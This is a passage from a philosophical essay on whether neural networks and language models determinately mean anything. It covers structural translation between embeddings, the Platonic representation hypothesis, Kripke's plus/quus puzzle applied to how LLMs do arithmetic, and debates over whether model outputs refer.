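The fourth encoding, which replaced the measurements with each sample's number in a list sorted by colour, did worse. In the second experiment, networks trained on these numbers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on the measurements. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the most likely cause. Even so, their conclusion that the method works regardless of how the inputs are encoded needs some qualification, because the method measures similarity across encodings but the similarity it finds may be low.

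Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that an extra hidden unit must add a dimension of meaning, as "wet, drinkable and H<sub>2</sub>O" adds something to "wet and drinkable". This assumes that each unit has a meaning of its own, which the new method doesn't require. Their worry about people's different histories is harder to answer. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may both recognise a dog, but they know very different things about dogs, so their points for "dog" may have different neighbours. Calvo Garzon notes that Laakso and Cottrell trained all their networks on versions of the same samples, so they never tested the effect of different histories. He predicts low correlations between networks trained on very different examples.

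### Finding a match without labels

Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had produced each point, so they measured how well a known match fitted, whereas a translator has to find the match. Suppose we erase the labels in the second network of the small example. If we swap A and C there, its three distances become 58, 80 and 42, but the correlation with the first network is still 0.91, so we can't tell from the distances which end is A and which is C.

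Whether shared structure singles out one translation depends on how symmetrical the structure is. Suppose three concepts in one network form a triangle with the same side lengths as a triangle formed by three concepts in another. If the triangles are equilateral, all six ways of matching the concepts preserve the distances between them. If exactly two sides are equal, two of the six do. If all the sides are different, only one does.

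For instance, suppose that in one network the distance from "rabbit" to "hare" is 3, from "rabbit" to "carrot" 5, and from "hare" to "carrot" 7. The other network has unlabelled points X, Y and Z, with distances of 10 from X to Y, 6 from Y to Z, and 14 from X to Z. Every distance in the second network is twice one in the first. The shortest is between Y and Z, so these must be "rabbit" and "hare" in some order. The longest is between X and Z, so these must be "hare" and "carrot" in some order. We can therefore work out, without a dictionary or a speaker, that Z is "hare", Y is "rabbit" and X is "carrot".

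Ten concepts allow 3,628,800 matches, but they also have 45 distances, so an exact tie is unlikely. In real networks the distances agree only roughly, so near-ties are a bigger problem. "Rabbit" and "hare" have nearly the same neighbours, so a match that swaps them may fit almost as well as one that doesn't.

In 2018, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues used this idea to translate words. They started with word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it. The English and Spanish embeddings were learned from separate texts. They trained a rotation of the English points until a neural network could no longer distinguish them from the Spanish ones, then refined it using the words that matched best. The first guess was right for 81.7% of English words, slightly more than the 81.4% of a comparable method that started with a bilingual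 dictionary. From English to Chinese, it was right for 32.5%, compared with 42.7% with a dictionary. Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić later found that the method did much worse when the two sets of texts covered different subjects, or when different programs had learned the two sets of embeddings.

Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) did something similar for text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Their system learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same passage embedded by both. The translations have to resemble the target model's embeddings, preserve the distances between passages, and yield the original when translated back. For the best pairs of models, the translations had a similarity of up to 0.92 with the true embeddings, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.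 The system could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error. Later that year, Guy Dar called this procedure computationally demanding and unstable, and obtained good matches with a simple linear map.

These results show that the points in real models are often asymmetrical enough for a computer to find the right match. But a match counts as right here if it agrees with a dictionary or pairs embeddings of the same passage. The results also cover only models trained on human text, much of it about the same things.

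### Do networks converge?

Translation by structure would work more widely if all capable networks ended up with the same arrangement. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are moving toward one. They call it the "platonic representation", after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and networks trained on either would converge on a statistical model of the reality behind both.

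Huh and colleagues argue for this mathematically in a simplified world, where each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. They consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. Suppose rabbits and carrots each appear in 10% of observations. They would appear together in 1% by chance, but they appear together in 4%, four times as often. In such a network, the similarity between the points for "rabbit" and "carrot" depends on the logarithm of this ratio, 4. Because each picture has one description, the ratio is the same in pictures and in words, so networks trained on pictures and networks trained on words learn the same similarities.

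Real descriptions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases. As examples, they ask whether words can convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". However, they found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

Huh and colleagues took each item's nearest neighbours in two networks and measured what share the networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. They also compared language models' activations for Wikipedia captions with vision models' activations for the matching pictures. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of every ten on average. They leave open whether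 the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

The trend also depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only when researchers count shared neighbours, and that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues propose a more modest "Aristotelian" alternative, that capable models converge in their local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about which points are connected from agreement about the distances between them. According to that paper, agreement about neighbours has proved robust, which supports the more modest view. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as "hopelessly replete" with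 measures.

Translation might still be possible even if only the neighbourhoods converge. In the example with unequal sides, "rabbit" is the nearest neighbour of both other concepts, "hare" is the nearest neighbour of one, and "carrot" of neither. These relations identify all three concepts without any distances. But this works only if the concepts have the same neighbours in both networks, and a score of 0.16 means that many neighbours differ. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues nevertheless matched many sets of image categories to their names in 2025 with no paired examples, so even the weak similarity between vision and language is sometimes enough.

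### What is left for Quine?

Quine imagined two bilinguals who speak both languages perfectly but translate between them differently. If one bilingual's translations preserve the arrangement of states inside the speakers and the other's don't, we would have a reason to prefer hers. This evidence, which Quine's linguist never had, would eliminate some rival translation manuals. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) answers the "gavagai" argument along these lines. It argues that shared conceptual structure should be our test of whether people and AI systems understand each other, because using the same words isn't enough.

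Quine could ask why preserving distances makes a translation right. Word embeddings often put "hot" close to "cold" because people use the two words in similar sentences, so distance doesn't simply measure difference in meaning. The best answer is that distances help to explain what a network does with new inputs, which makes them more than a convenience for the translator, but this needs checking in each case. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing patterns of similarity can mislead researchers about how two systems work, and Rane and colleagues agree that matching representations don't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

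Calvo Garzon argues that some of Quine's rival manuals would pass the structural test anyway. He replaces "undetached rabbit part" with "99% undetached rabbit part", which applies to a rabbit minus a small piece. This avoids Gareth Evans's objection about the brown rabbit with a white foot. A foot is much less than 99% of a rabbit, so "white" can keep its ordinary meaning. If the translator treats cats the same way, "white" is related to "99% undetached cat part" just as it is to "99% undetached rabbit part".

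Calvo Garzon then imagines one network trained on a foreign language, another on ordinary English translations such as "There is a white rabbit", and a third on translations such as "There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part". He predicts that the second and third would match the first equally well. Churchland replied privately that the third network would also have to learn about fractions and parts, and that this would show in its activations. Calvo Garzon answered that a network for the whole of English would have to learn the words for fractions and parts anyway.

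That answer seems to help Churchland. A network for the whole of English presumably has different states for "rabbit" and "99% undetached rabbit part", and those states have different neighbours. If speakers use "gavagai" as English speakers use "rabbit", its neighbours will probably resemble those of "rabbit" more than those of the longer phrase. The structural test would then select "rabbit" as the translation.

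But "rabbit" is another word, or another pattern of activations, and it needs interpreting too. Quine's permutation argument applies to both networks together. We can take both "gavagai" and "rabbit" to refer to undetached rabbit parts, and reinterpret everything else to fit, without changing any activation or distance. Even a perfect, unique match shows only that two states have the same content, if they have any. The same difficulty arose with Frege's two mathematicians.

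### Newman's objection

Perhaps we could match a network directly with the world instead. Townsend (2023) describes such theories, on which the relations between representations correspond to how the things they represent are organised. The state for "rabbit" would then stand for rabbits because its place among the network's states matches the place of rabbits among things in the world.

The mathematician Max Newman had found a problem with such proposals in 1928, when he replied to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, not what it is made of. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure we like, as long as it contains enough things. For example, we can define a relation that assigns 3 to a teapot and the Moon, 5 to the teapot and Oslo, and 7 to the Moon and Oslo. These three things then have the same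 structure as "rabbit", "hare" and "carrot" in the earlier example. If we allow any relation, the claim that a network shares the world's structure means only that the world contains at least as many things as the network has states.

The convergence hypothesis is open to this objection on one reading. Huh and colleagues say that we can treat the events in their simplified world either as states of the world at particular times or as mere labels for observations, with no further physical meaning. On the second reading, networks could converge perfectly and we would still not know what they had converged on beyond the observations.

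One reply is to specify the relation in advance. The claim that a network's states for cities are arranged according to the distances between the cities in kilometres isn't trivial, because it could be false. But such a match still doesn't identify the cities uniquely, since their town halls are arranged in almost the same way.

Another reply, which was the second half of Churchland's proposal, is that something other than structure ties some points to the world. Structure can then extend the interpretation from those points to many others. For example, if we know what one corner of an equilateral triangle stands for, two possible matches remain instead of six, and if we know two corners, only one remains. But we need a causal theory of content, or something like it, to say what fixes the first points. Calvo Garzon adds that such ties still wouldn't determine whether a point stands for rabbits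 or undetached rabbit parts.

### Translating through a shared world

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) approaches translation without comparing the arrangement of states. It studies pairs of networks that learn to cooperate in a game by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, each network drives a car towards a crossing and can't see the other car. The networks develop their own code, which the researchers call neuralese. No one speaks both neuralese and English, but people can play the same game using English.

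A message and an English phrase count as translations of each other if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Suppose that after a message there is a 90% chance that the other car is entering the crossing and a 10% chance that it is waiting. "Going in" is a perfect translation if people's use of it gives the same probabilities, and "stopping" is a poor one if it gives 20% and 80%. The method calculates how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, averages this over the situations in which the message is likely to occur, and chooses the phrase with the smallest average difference.

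Andreas and colleagues rejected matching messages by the actions they lead to, because this can favor a false translation. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon has many sides, but given the shapes' sizes, only the word "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever for it. A translator who cared only about winning would therefore translate "hexagon" as "few". Andreas and colleagues prefer "many" because they want people to form true beliefs about what the network is communicating.

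They also proved that this preference can't reduce rewards much in a simplified game. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average difference in beliefs is at most *D*, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) on average compared with one who knows the code. With a *D* of 0.005, for example, the loss is at most 0.1.

The shared game can settle choices between translations that structure leaves open. In a code with just two messages, "going in" and "waiting", there is only one distance between messages, so structure alone can't determine which is which, but anyone who can see the cars can tell. In this respect the method is closer to that of Quine's linguist, who watches the rabbit with the speaker, than to Laakso and Cottrell's. It also has the same limits as the linguist's method. The researchers decide in advance how to describe the possible situations, and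 a message about a rabbit would lead to the same beliefs about those situations as a message about an undetached rabbit part. The method would find no difference between the two messages, so it would count each as a perfect translation of the other.

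## Can a finite system mean addition, and does that take consciousness?

No sighting of an animal could show whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", but two rival readings of arithmetic may agree on every sum anyone has done so far and give different answers to the next one. The American philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022) based a sceptical argument on this possibility in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, not as his own position.

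### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* notes that everyone has a limit on the size of the numbers they have added. Suppose, for example, that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that 125 doesn't fit what you used to mean by "+". He suggests that you meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

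| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 41 | 64 | 64 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Kripke's sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you made "+" stand for plus and not quus. Quine considered mainly outward behaviour, but the sceptic also lets you appeal to anything in your mind.

Any rule you use to explain "+" contains further words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too. Suppose you say that you learned to join a heap of *x* marbles with a heap of *y* marbles and count the result. The sceptic can reply that perhaps by "count" you meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5.

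### Kripke's objections to dispositions

A natural reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed all along to answer 125. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing triggers it, such as the fragility of a glass on a shelf.

Kripke objects that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished hearing them, so you have no disposition to add them. Your dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that agrees with addition on every sum you could do and gives 5 for the rest. Kripke says that nobody knows what you would answer if you had unlimited time and a much bigger brain, and that you might go mad. If we stipulate that you would still be adding, we assume what we set out to explain.

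Jerry Fodor replied that the gas laws describe perfectly elastic molecules, and nobody knows everything that would happen if such molecules existed. We accept the idealisation because it explains how real gases behave. The reply is fair, but it brings the dispositional answer close to interpretationism. Plus is now the right idealisation because it best explains the sums you actually do.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Tom always forgets to carry, so he answers 85 when asked for 36 + 59. If he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, 85 is the right answer, and Tom never makes a mistake. We could set aside the dispositions that cause his errors, but Kripke thinks we can't identify them without assuming that Tom means plus.

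Finally, Kripke objects that dispositions determine what you *will* answer, not what you *should*. If you mean plus, 125 is the right answer even if you are tired and about to say 115. Even philosophers who deny that meaning something creates any real obligation still need a difference between correct and incorrect answers, and dispositions don't provide one.

### The complete list of a network's answers

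A language model's weights normally stay fixed in use, and it can take in only a limited amount of text. It can therefore be given only finitely many sums, and in principle we could list its answer to each one. Suppose it could take numbers of up to 1,000 digits and added them all correctly. Its answers would fit addition, but they would fit equally well a function that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 whenever a number is longer.

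Kripke also discussed adding machines, whose gears may slip or melt. Whether this counts as a malfunction depends on the program the designer had in mind, so we would then have to explain what the designer meant. With a language model we can't even appeal to such a program, because nobody wrote instructions for adding into its weights.

### How language models add

If a model's answers don't settle which function it computes, its method might. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

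Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations for a number lie roughly on a generalised helix. We can picture it as a straight scale for the number's size, together with four dials that go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 36 + 59, the ten-dial starts at 6 and turns by 9, which takes it past zero to 5. The hundred-dial turns from 36 to 95. When they replaced GPT-J's activations with ones calculated from the helix, these did nearly as much to restore the right answer as the real activations. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for the sum.

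Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a final 5. Together they give 95. The feature for "6 and 9" also helps with tasks that don't look like sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, where the year before the journal's founding was 1959, and the feature helped it reach 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

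When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but it had used the same two paths as before. They explain that the model learned to describe sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a different process. Its description is therefore poor evidence of its method. But this mismatch doesn't show that Claude fails to mean plus. Few people could describe how their brains get from 36 and 59 to 95, and different methods can compute the same function.

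The internal states can also fit rival functions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations for the August question into a plain sum, the probabilities of the answers 14 and 114 both rose. In some such cases, the higher number became the more probable answer.

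Dials that go round every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 are in the same position for 14 and 114, so the dials alone don't distinguish ordinary addition from a function that ignores hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds here because questions about months never need them.

### Is a wrong answer a mistake?

Models usually write a sum from left to right, so they have to predict each carry before writing the digits to its right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that they rely on the next column to do this. For 147 + 291, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 13, so there is a carry and the answer begins with 4. For 147 + 256, the tens add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units. The answer is 403, but a model that looks only at the tens to predict the carry has too little information to choose between 3 and 4 as the first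 digit.

If such a model always begins with 3, it follows a rule that differs from plus on a specific class of sums, as quus does. We can say either that it adds and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it computes this other function perfectly.

The results in *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) favour calling the errors mistakes. The paper tests Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and proposes that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds. The carry is 1, so the first digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. The errors fit the pattern expected if the estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Noise of that size would rarely change the digit when the true value is 1.51. But if the true value were 1.98, the estimate would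 reach 2 about 34% of the time, and the digit would be one too high.

As this predicts, the errors clustered where the true value was close to a whole number. Even when the model chose the wrong digit, its activations often contained the information needed for the right one. Wen and colleagues used one probe to read off the sum of a column's digits and another to estimate the carry. If the model's digit didn't match that sum plus any plausible carry, they replaced it with the digit the two probes implied. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%.

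If we ignore tiny variations in the hardware and always take the most probable token, the network gives the same answer to the same problem every time. It computes one fixed function, errors included. It is natural to describe that function as a good method that sometimes slips, but the "noise" is part of the researchers' description.

Models can fail much more often on longer numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave Qwen3-32B a rule for adding digit by digit and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but only 39 with 35-digit numbers. It had followed the rule correctly in only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools might extend a model's range.

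They also track the addition accuracy of several models, which collapses on numbers longer than those in training, and they think the problem of plus and quus predicts this. But Kripke's sceptic challenges someone who answers 125, and he would raise the same doubt about a model that never got a sum wrong, so he doesn't predict any failure.

To decide whether a wrong answer is a mistake, we can ask whether the model corrects it when checking its work, whether its activations still contain the right digit, and whether training rewarded correct sums. We can also compare its answers with each other. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions models that give different answers when the two numbers are swapped, so at least one of those answers isn't the correct sum.

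Such evidence can make "it adds but makes mistakes" a better explanation than a new function tailored to every wrong answer. The tailored function resembles the always-right reading of Anna and her umbrella. But this evidence can't rule out functions that differ from addition only on numbers too long for the model to take in.

### Community, simplicity and basic facts

In the solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about you makes it true that you mean plus, but people can still be entitled to say that you do. They say that a child means plus once her answers agree with theirs often enough, and from then on they treat her odd answers as mistakes. This explains why it is useful to call an answer a mistake, but it doesn't supply the fact the sceptic asked for. The community's agreement couldn't supply it either, because its members' combined dispositions are still finite.

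Barman and colleagues distinguish people from models here because speakers remain answerable to a continuing practice, while a benchmark only compares a model with people's past judgements. This is true of benchmarks, but users also correct models in conversation, and developers can train models on those corrections. Models therefore take part in the practice to some extent, though a user's correction usually doesn't change a model's weights.

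Another answer is that you meant plus because it is simpler than quus. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which you meant. This is a good reply to anyone who offers simplicity as evidence, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks simplicity helps to *make* an interpretation correct, as Lewis thought the naturalness of properties does.

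Quus does badly by that standard. We can define it from plus by adding one exception, but quus matches plus only for the 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, so nobody could recover plus from it without defining addition from scratch. The sceptic can choose a better rival, which adds 1 to the ordinary sum whenever either number is 57 or more. Someone who started with this function could define plus from it just as briefly, by subtracting 1 in those cases.

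We can still prefer plus because we can build it from repeated steps of "one more" without exception. The sceptic will ask why we should measure simplicity by those steps. Armstrong and Mindermann faced a similar question about which programming languages are reasonable. An objective interpretationist has to answer the sceptic's question, but doesn't have to find a state that contains infinitely many sums.

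Some philosophers hold instead that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, which doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke grants that this view may be impossible to refute, but he calls it desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. He doesn't see how a state of a finite mind could determine infinitely many answers. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, replied that ordinary intentions are similar. You know what you intend without inferring it, and your intention can cover cases you have never considered. This comparison makes the view less strange when applied to people, but it gives us no way to find out whether a network is in such a state.

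Kripke argues that Frege's senses don't explain how a finite mind can mean addition. The sense of "plus" could determine the whole function without anyone's mind having to contain it, but you would still have to grasp that sense and not the sense of "quus". Whatever happens in your mind when you grasp a sense is finite, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a grasp of one sense and not the other. Frege called grasping mysterious and had no answer to this question.

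### Arguments from conscious thought

The remaining possibility is that people have something a network may lack. In "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), John Searle used Quine's own reasoning against him:

1. If outward behaviour settled all the facts about meaning, there would be no fact about whether I mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.
2. I know in my own case that I mean rabbits.
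3. Therefore, outward behaviour doesn't settle all the facts about meaning.

A follower of Quine can question what the second premise establishes. "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" stays true if we reinterpret "rabbit" the same way in both places. Searle would answer that he is reporting what he is aware of, and that we couldn't even understand Quine's examples unless we grasped the difference between a rabbit and a rabbit part. This answer has some force, but the argument doesn't show that only conscious thought is determinate, because the missing facts could be unconscious facts about the brain. Searle later argued separately that a mental state can have a definite content only if it is at least potentially conscious.

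The American philosopher James Ross reached a stronger conclusion in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992):

1. When people add, their thinking has exactly one form, that of addition.
2. No physical process has exactly one such form, because each fits several incompatible functions.
3. Therefore, when people add, their thinking is not wholly a physical process.

On this view, calculators and language models only simulate addition. Ross defends the first premise by arguing that if our thinking never had a definite form, we would never reason validly, and that anyone who denies that it has one undermines their own reasoning. This resembles Boghossian's coherence objection. However, an interpretationist can hold that our thinking has a definite form because addition is the best interpretation of it, and can say the same about some physical processes. Ross supports the second premise with Kripke's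 argument, but Kripke's sceptic would also ask what makes an immaterial process plus and not quus.

Neither of Ross's premises mentions consciousness. Terence Horgan and John Tienson made it central in a 2002 paper, and Horgan later developed the view with George Graham. According to their theory of *phenomenal intentionality*, some states have content because of what it is like to be in them. Their argument for determinate content runs roughly as follows:

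1. Some of our thoughts have determinate content.
2. Behaviour, causes and functional roles leave several contents equally good.
3. What it is like to think such a thought does settle its content.
4. Therefore, determinate content has its source in conscious experience.

Horgan and Tienson say that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. This might only be because the words are different, but they reply with sentences like "Visiting relatives can be boring", where the words stay the same and the experience changes depending on whether we take the relatives to be guests or hosts. This is good evidence that understanding can affect experience. It doesn't show that experience determines content, because the experience might result from understanding the sentence one way.

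Plus and quus are a harder test for this theory. Kripke asks us to suppose that meaning plus comes with a feeling of its own, like a headache. He doesn't see how you could work out from that feeling that you should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. The experience of adding 23 and 41 doesn't seem to distinguish the two functions either. Someone who meant quus could have the same inner speech and the same sense of having understood, since plus and quus give the same answer when both numbers are below 57.

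A defender can say that, unlike a headache, understanding has a content that is part of what the experience is like. When you compare plus with quus, you seem to be aware that you never intended an exception at 57. This is plausible for exceptions you can think of, but other rivals to plus make exceptions only for numbers too long for anyone to think about. You might be aware of a general intention to allow no exceptions, but the sceptic will ask what makes "no exceptions" cover those numbers. If the defender answers that the experience simply has this content, they are treating meaning as a basic fact and adding that it is conscious.

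Conscious experience may help determine whether a word refers to rabbits or to arrangements of rabbit parts, since seeing one animal plausibly differs from seeing an arrangement of parts. It gives less reason to think that a person can determinately mean plus while a network can't. Even if the network isn't conscious, nobody has shown how consciousness would rule out the rival functions.

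## What do the rival views say about a language model's words and beliefs?

Suppose a language model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." This looks like a mistake, because Kurt Gödel proved it, not Giuseppe Peano. But the sentence is false only if it means something, and the model is mistaken only if it believes what it wrote. Whether the sentence has meaning is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs. An encyclopedia contains meaningful sentences without believing them, and a dog may have beliefs even though it can't write.

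### Can a model inherit the reference of its words?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare the model with some ants and a student. The ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence about Peano. The student, Luke, has read one short, mistaken article about Peano and knows nothing else about him. When Luke texts the same sentence to a friend, he still says something false about Peano, whereas the ants say nothing. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever best fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

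The example supports externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on its history in a community of speakers. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended this view in the 1970s. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms with the word "elm", because they use it for whatever the experts use it for. A sceptic may say that a language model receives only the shapes of words, and that shapes don't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model receives words that people have already used to refer to things. That history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to it.

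Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. The model would have to belong to the community of speakers, which may require intending to use words as the community does. A young child can have this intention without being able to describe it, and they leave open whether a model can have it. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in isolation since birth and has learned language only through a text screen. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation from the world prevents reference. But Izzy has a human mind, so his case doesn't show that a model has the right intention.

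Externalism also makes a model's words at most as determinate as ours. The history of "rabbit" goes back to people who met undetached rabbit parts whenever they met rabbits. If speakers determinately mean rabbits, a model may inherit that meaning from them, but the inheritance doesn't explain why speakers mean rabbits.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for names and words like "water", but not for language in general. They doubt that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to any object. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and a model has no location of the relevant kind. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that a history of use can give "democracy" a meaning without leading back to an object. "Here" is harder for them to explain, though readers easily understand a model's sentence "Here is the list you asked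 for."

Baggio and Murphy also hold that people, not words, refer to things. In their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks, but differ in how the reader responds and what the reader takes Luke to intend. They think a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it was. But this example doesn't count against externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that the model's words wouldn't refer, since nobody ever used the trails to refer to anything.

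### Are a model's sentences meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a much stronger conclusion:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. Therefore, the sentences they produce have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a cricket bat, so they think she said something true. Yet most people would say she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could have had a different meaning under different conventions, and a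 speaker's intentions connect her words with one set of them.

The intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she means the animal if the first concept leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything similar happens in a language model. A model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as words. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens.

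The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the model's later layers take account of the preceding words, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. In the couplet about the carrot, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a "rabbit" state before it wrote the line ending in "rabbit", and changing that state changed the line. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require an implicit intention to be an internal representation that explains what the speaker says, and the "rabbit" state comes close to that. They can object that the state has many possible interpretations, but so do the states of Sita's brain. They need to explain why her concept stands for the animal, and then show that the explanation doesn't apply to the model.

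Kripke himself supported their first premise, holding that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. If you hear about Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, you don't refer to the emperor. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answered in 2021 that this requirement may suit people but not machines. They proposed that a name a system uses can refer to the main causal source of the information associated with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a famous boxer might be the main source for "Muhammad", so the name would refer to him even when the model tells another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to a rule based only on training. A better rule would also be based on which Muhammad supplied the information in the current conversation.

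If a model's sentences mean nothing, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model replies that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. In their view, the reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote it, and takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the reply relevant and informative. They call the result "ersatz meaning". An interpretationist would choose the same reading for much the same reasons, but would say that those reasons make it correct.

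### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first argue that sentences can have meaning that doesn't depend on their producer's intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. Unlike a copier, a language model writes new sentences, but these could inherit meaning too. For example, a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The program takes the name from one text and the sentence structure from another.

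Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model does something similar on a larger scale. Its words come from its training text, and it combines them intelligibly because the training text was intelligible. They judge that if a program picking words at random happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't really sensitive to intelligibility. Suppose people had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on their texts would have the same weights and write the same sentences, so, they argue, it must be responding to statistical patterns and not to what people can understand. But a photocopier responds only to ink, and its copies still mean what the originals meant. The model's sentences could mean one thing in our world and another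 in the imagined one, just as the drinks machine's state meant different coins in different countries. The example does show that the weights alone wouldn't determine what the sentences mean.

Invented names are a bigger problem for the comparison with a photocopier. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe their life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have got that reference from the training text if nobody had called him that. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts, which nobody could have named before the model drew them.

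The names might refer because of somebody else's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- *The people who rated the model's answers.* A model that had never received such ratings could probably invent names too.
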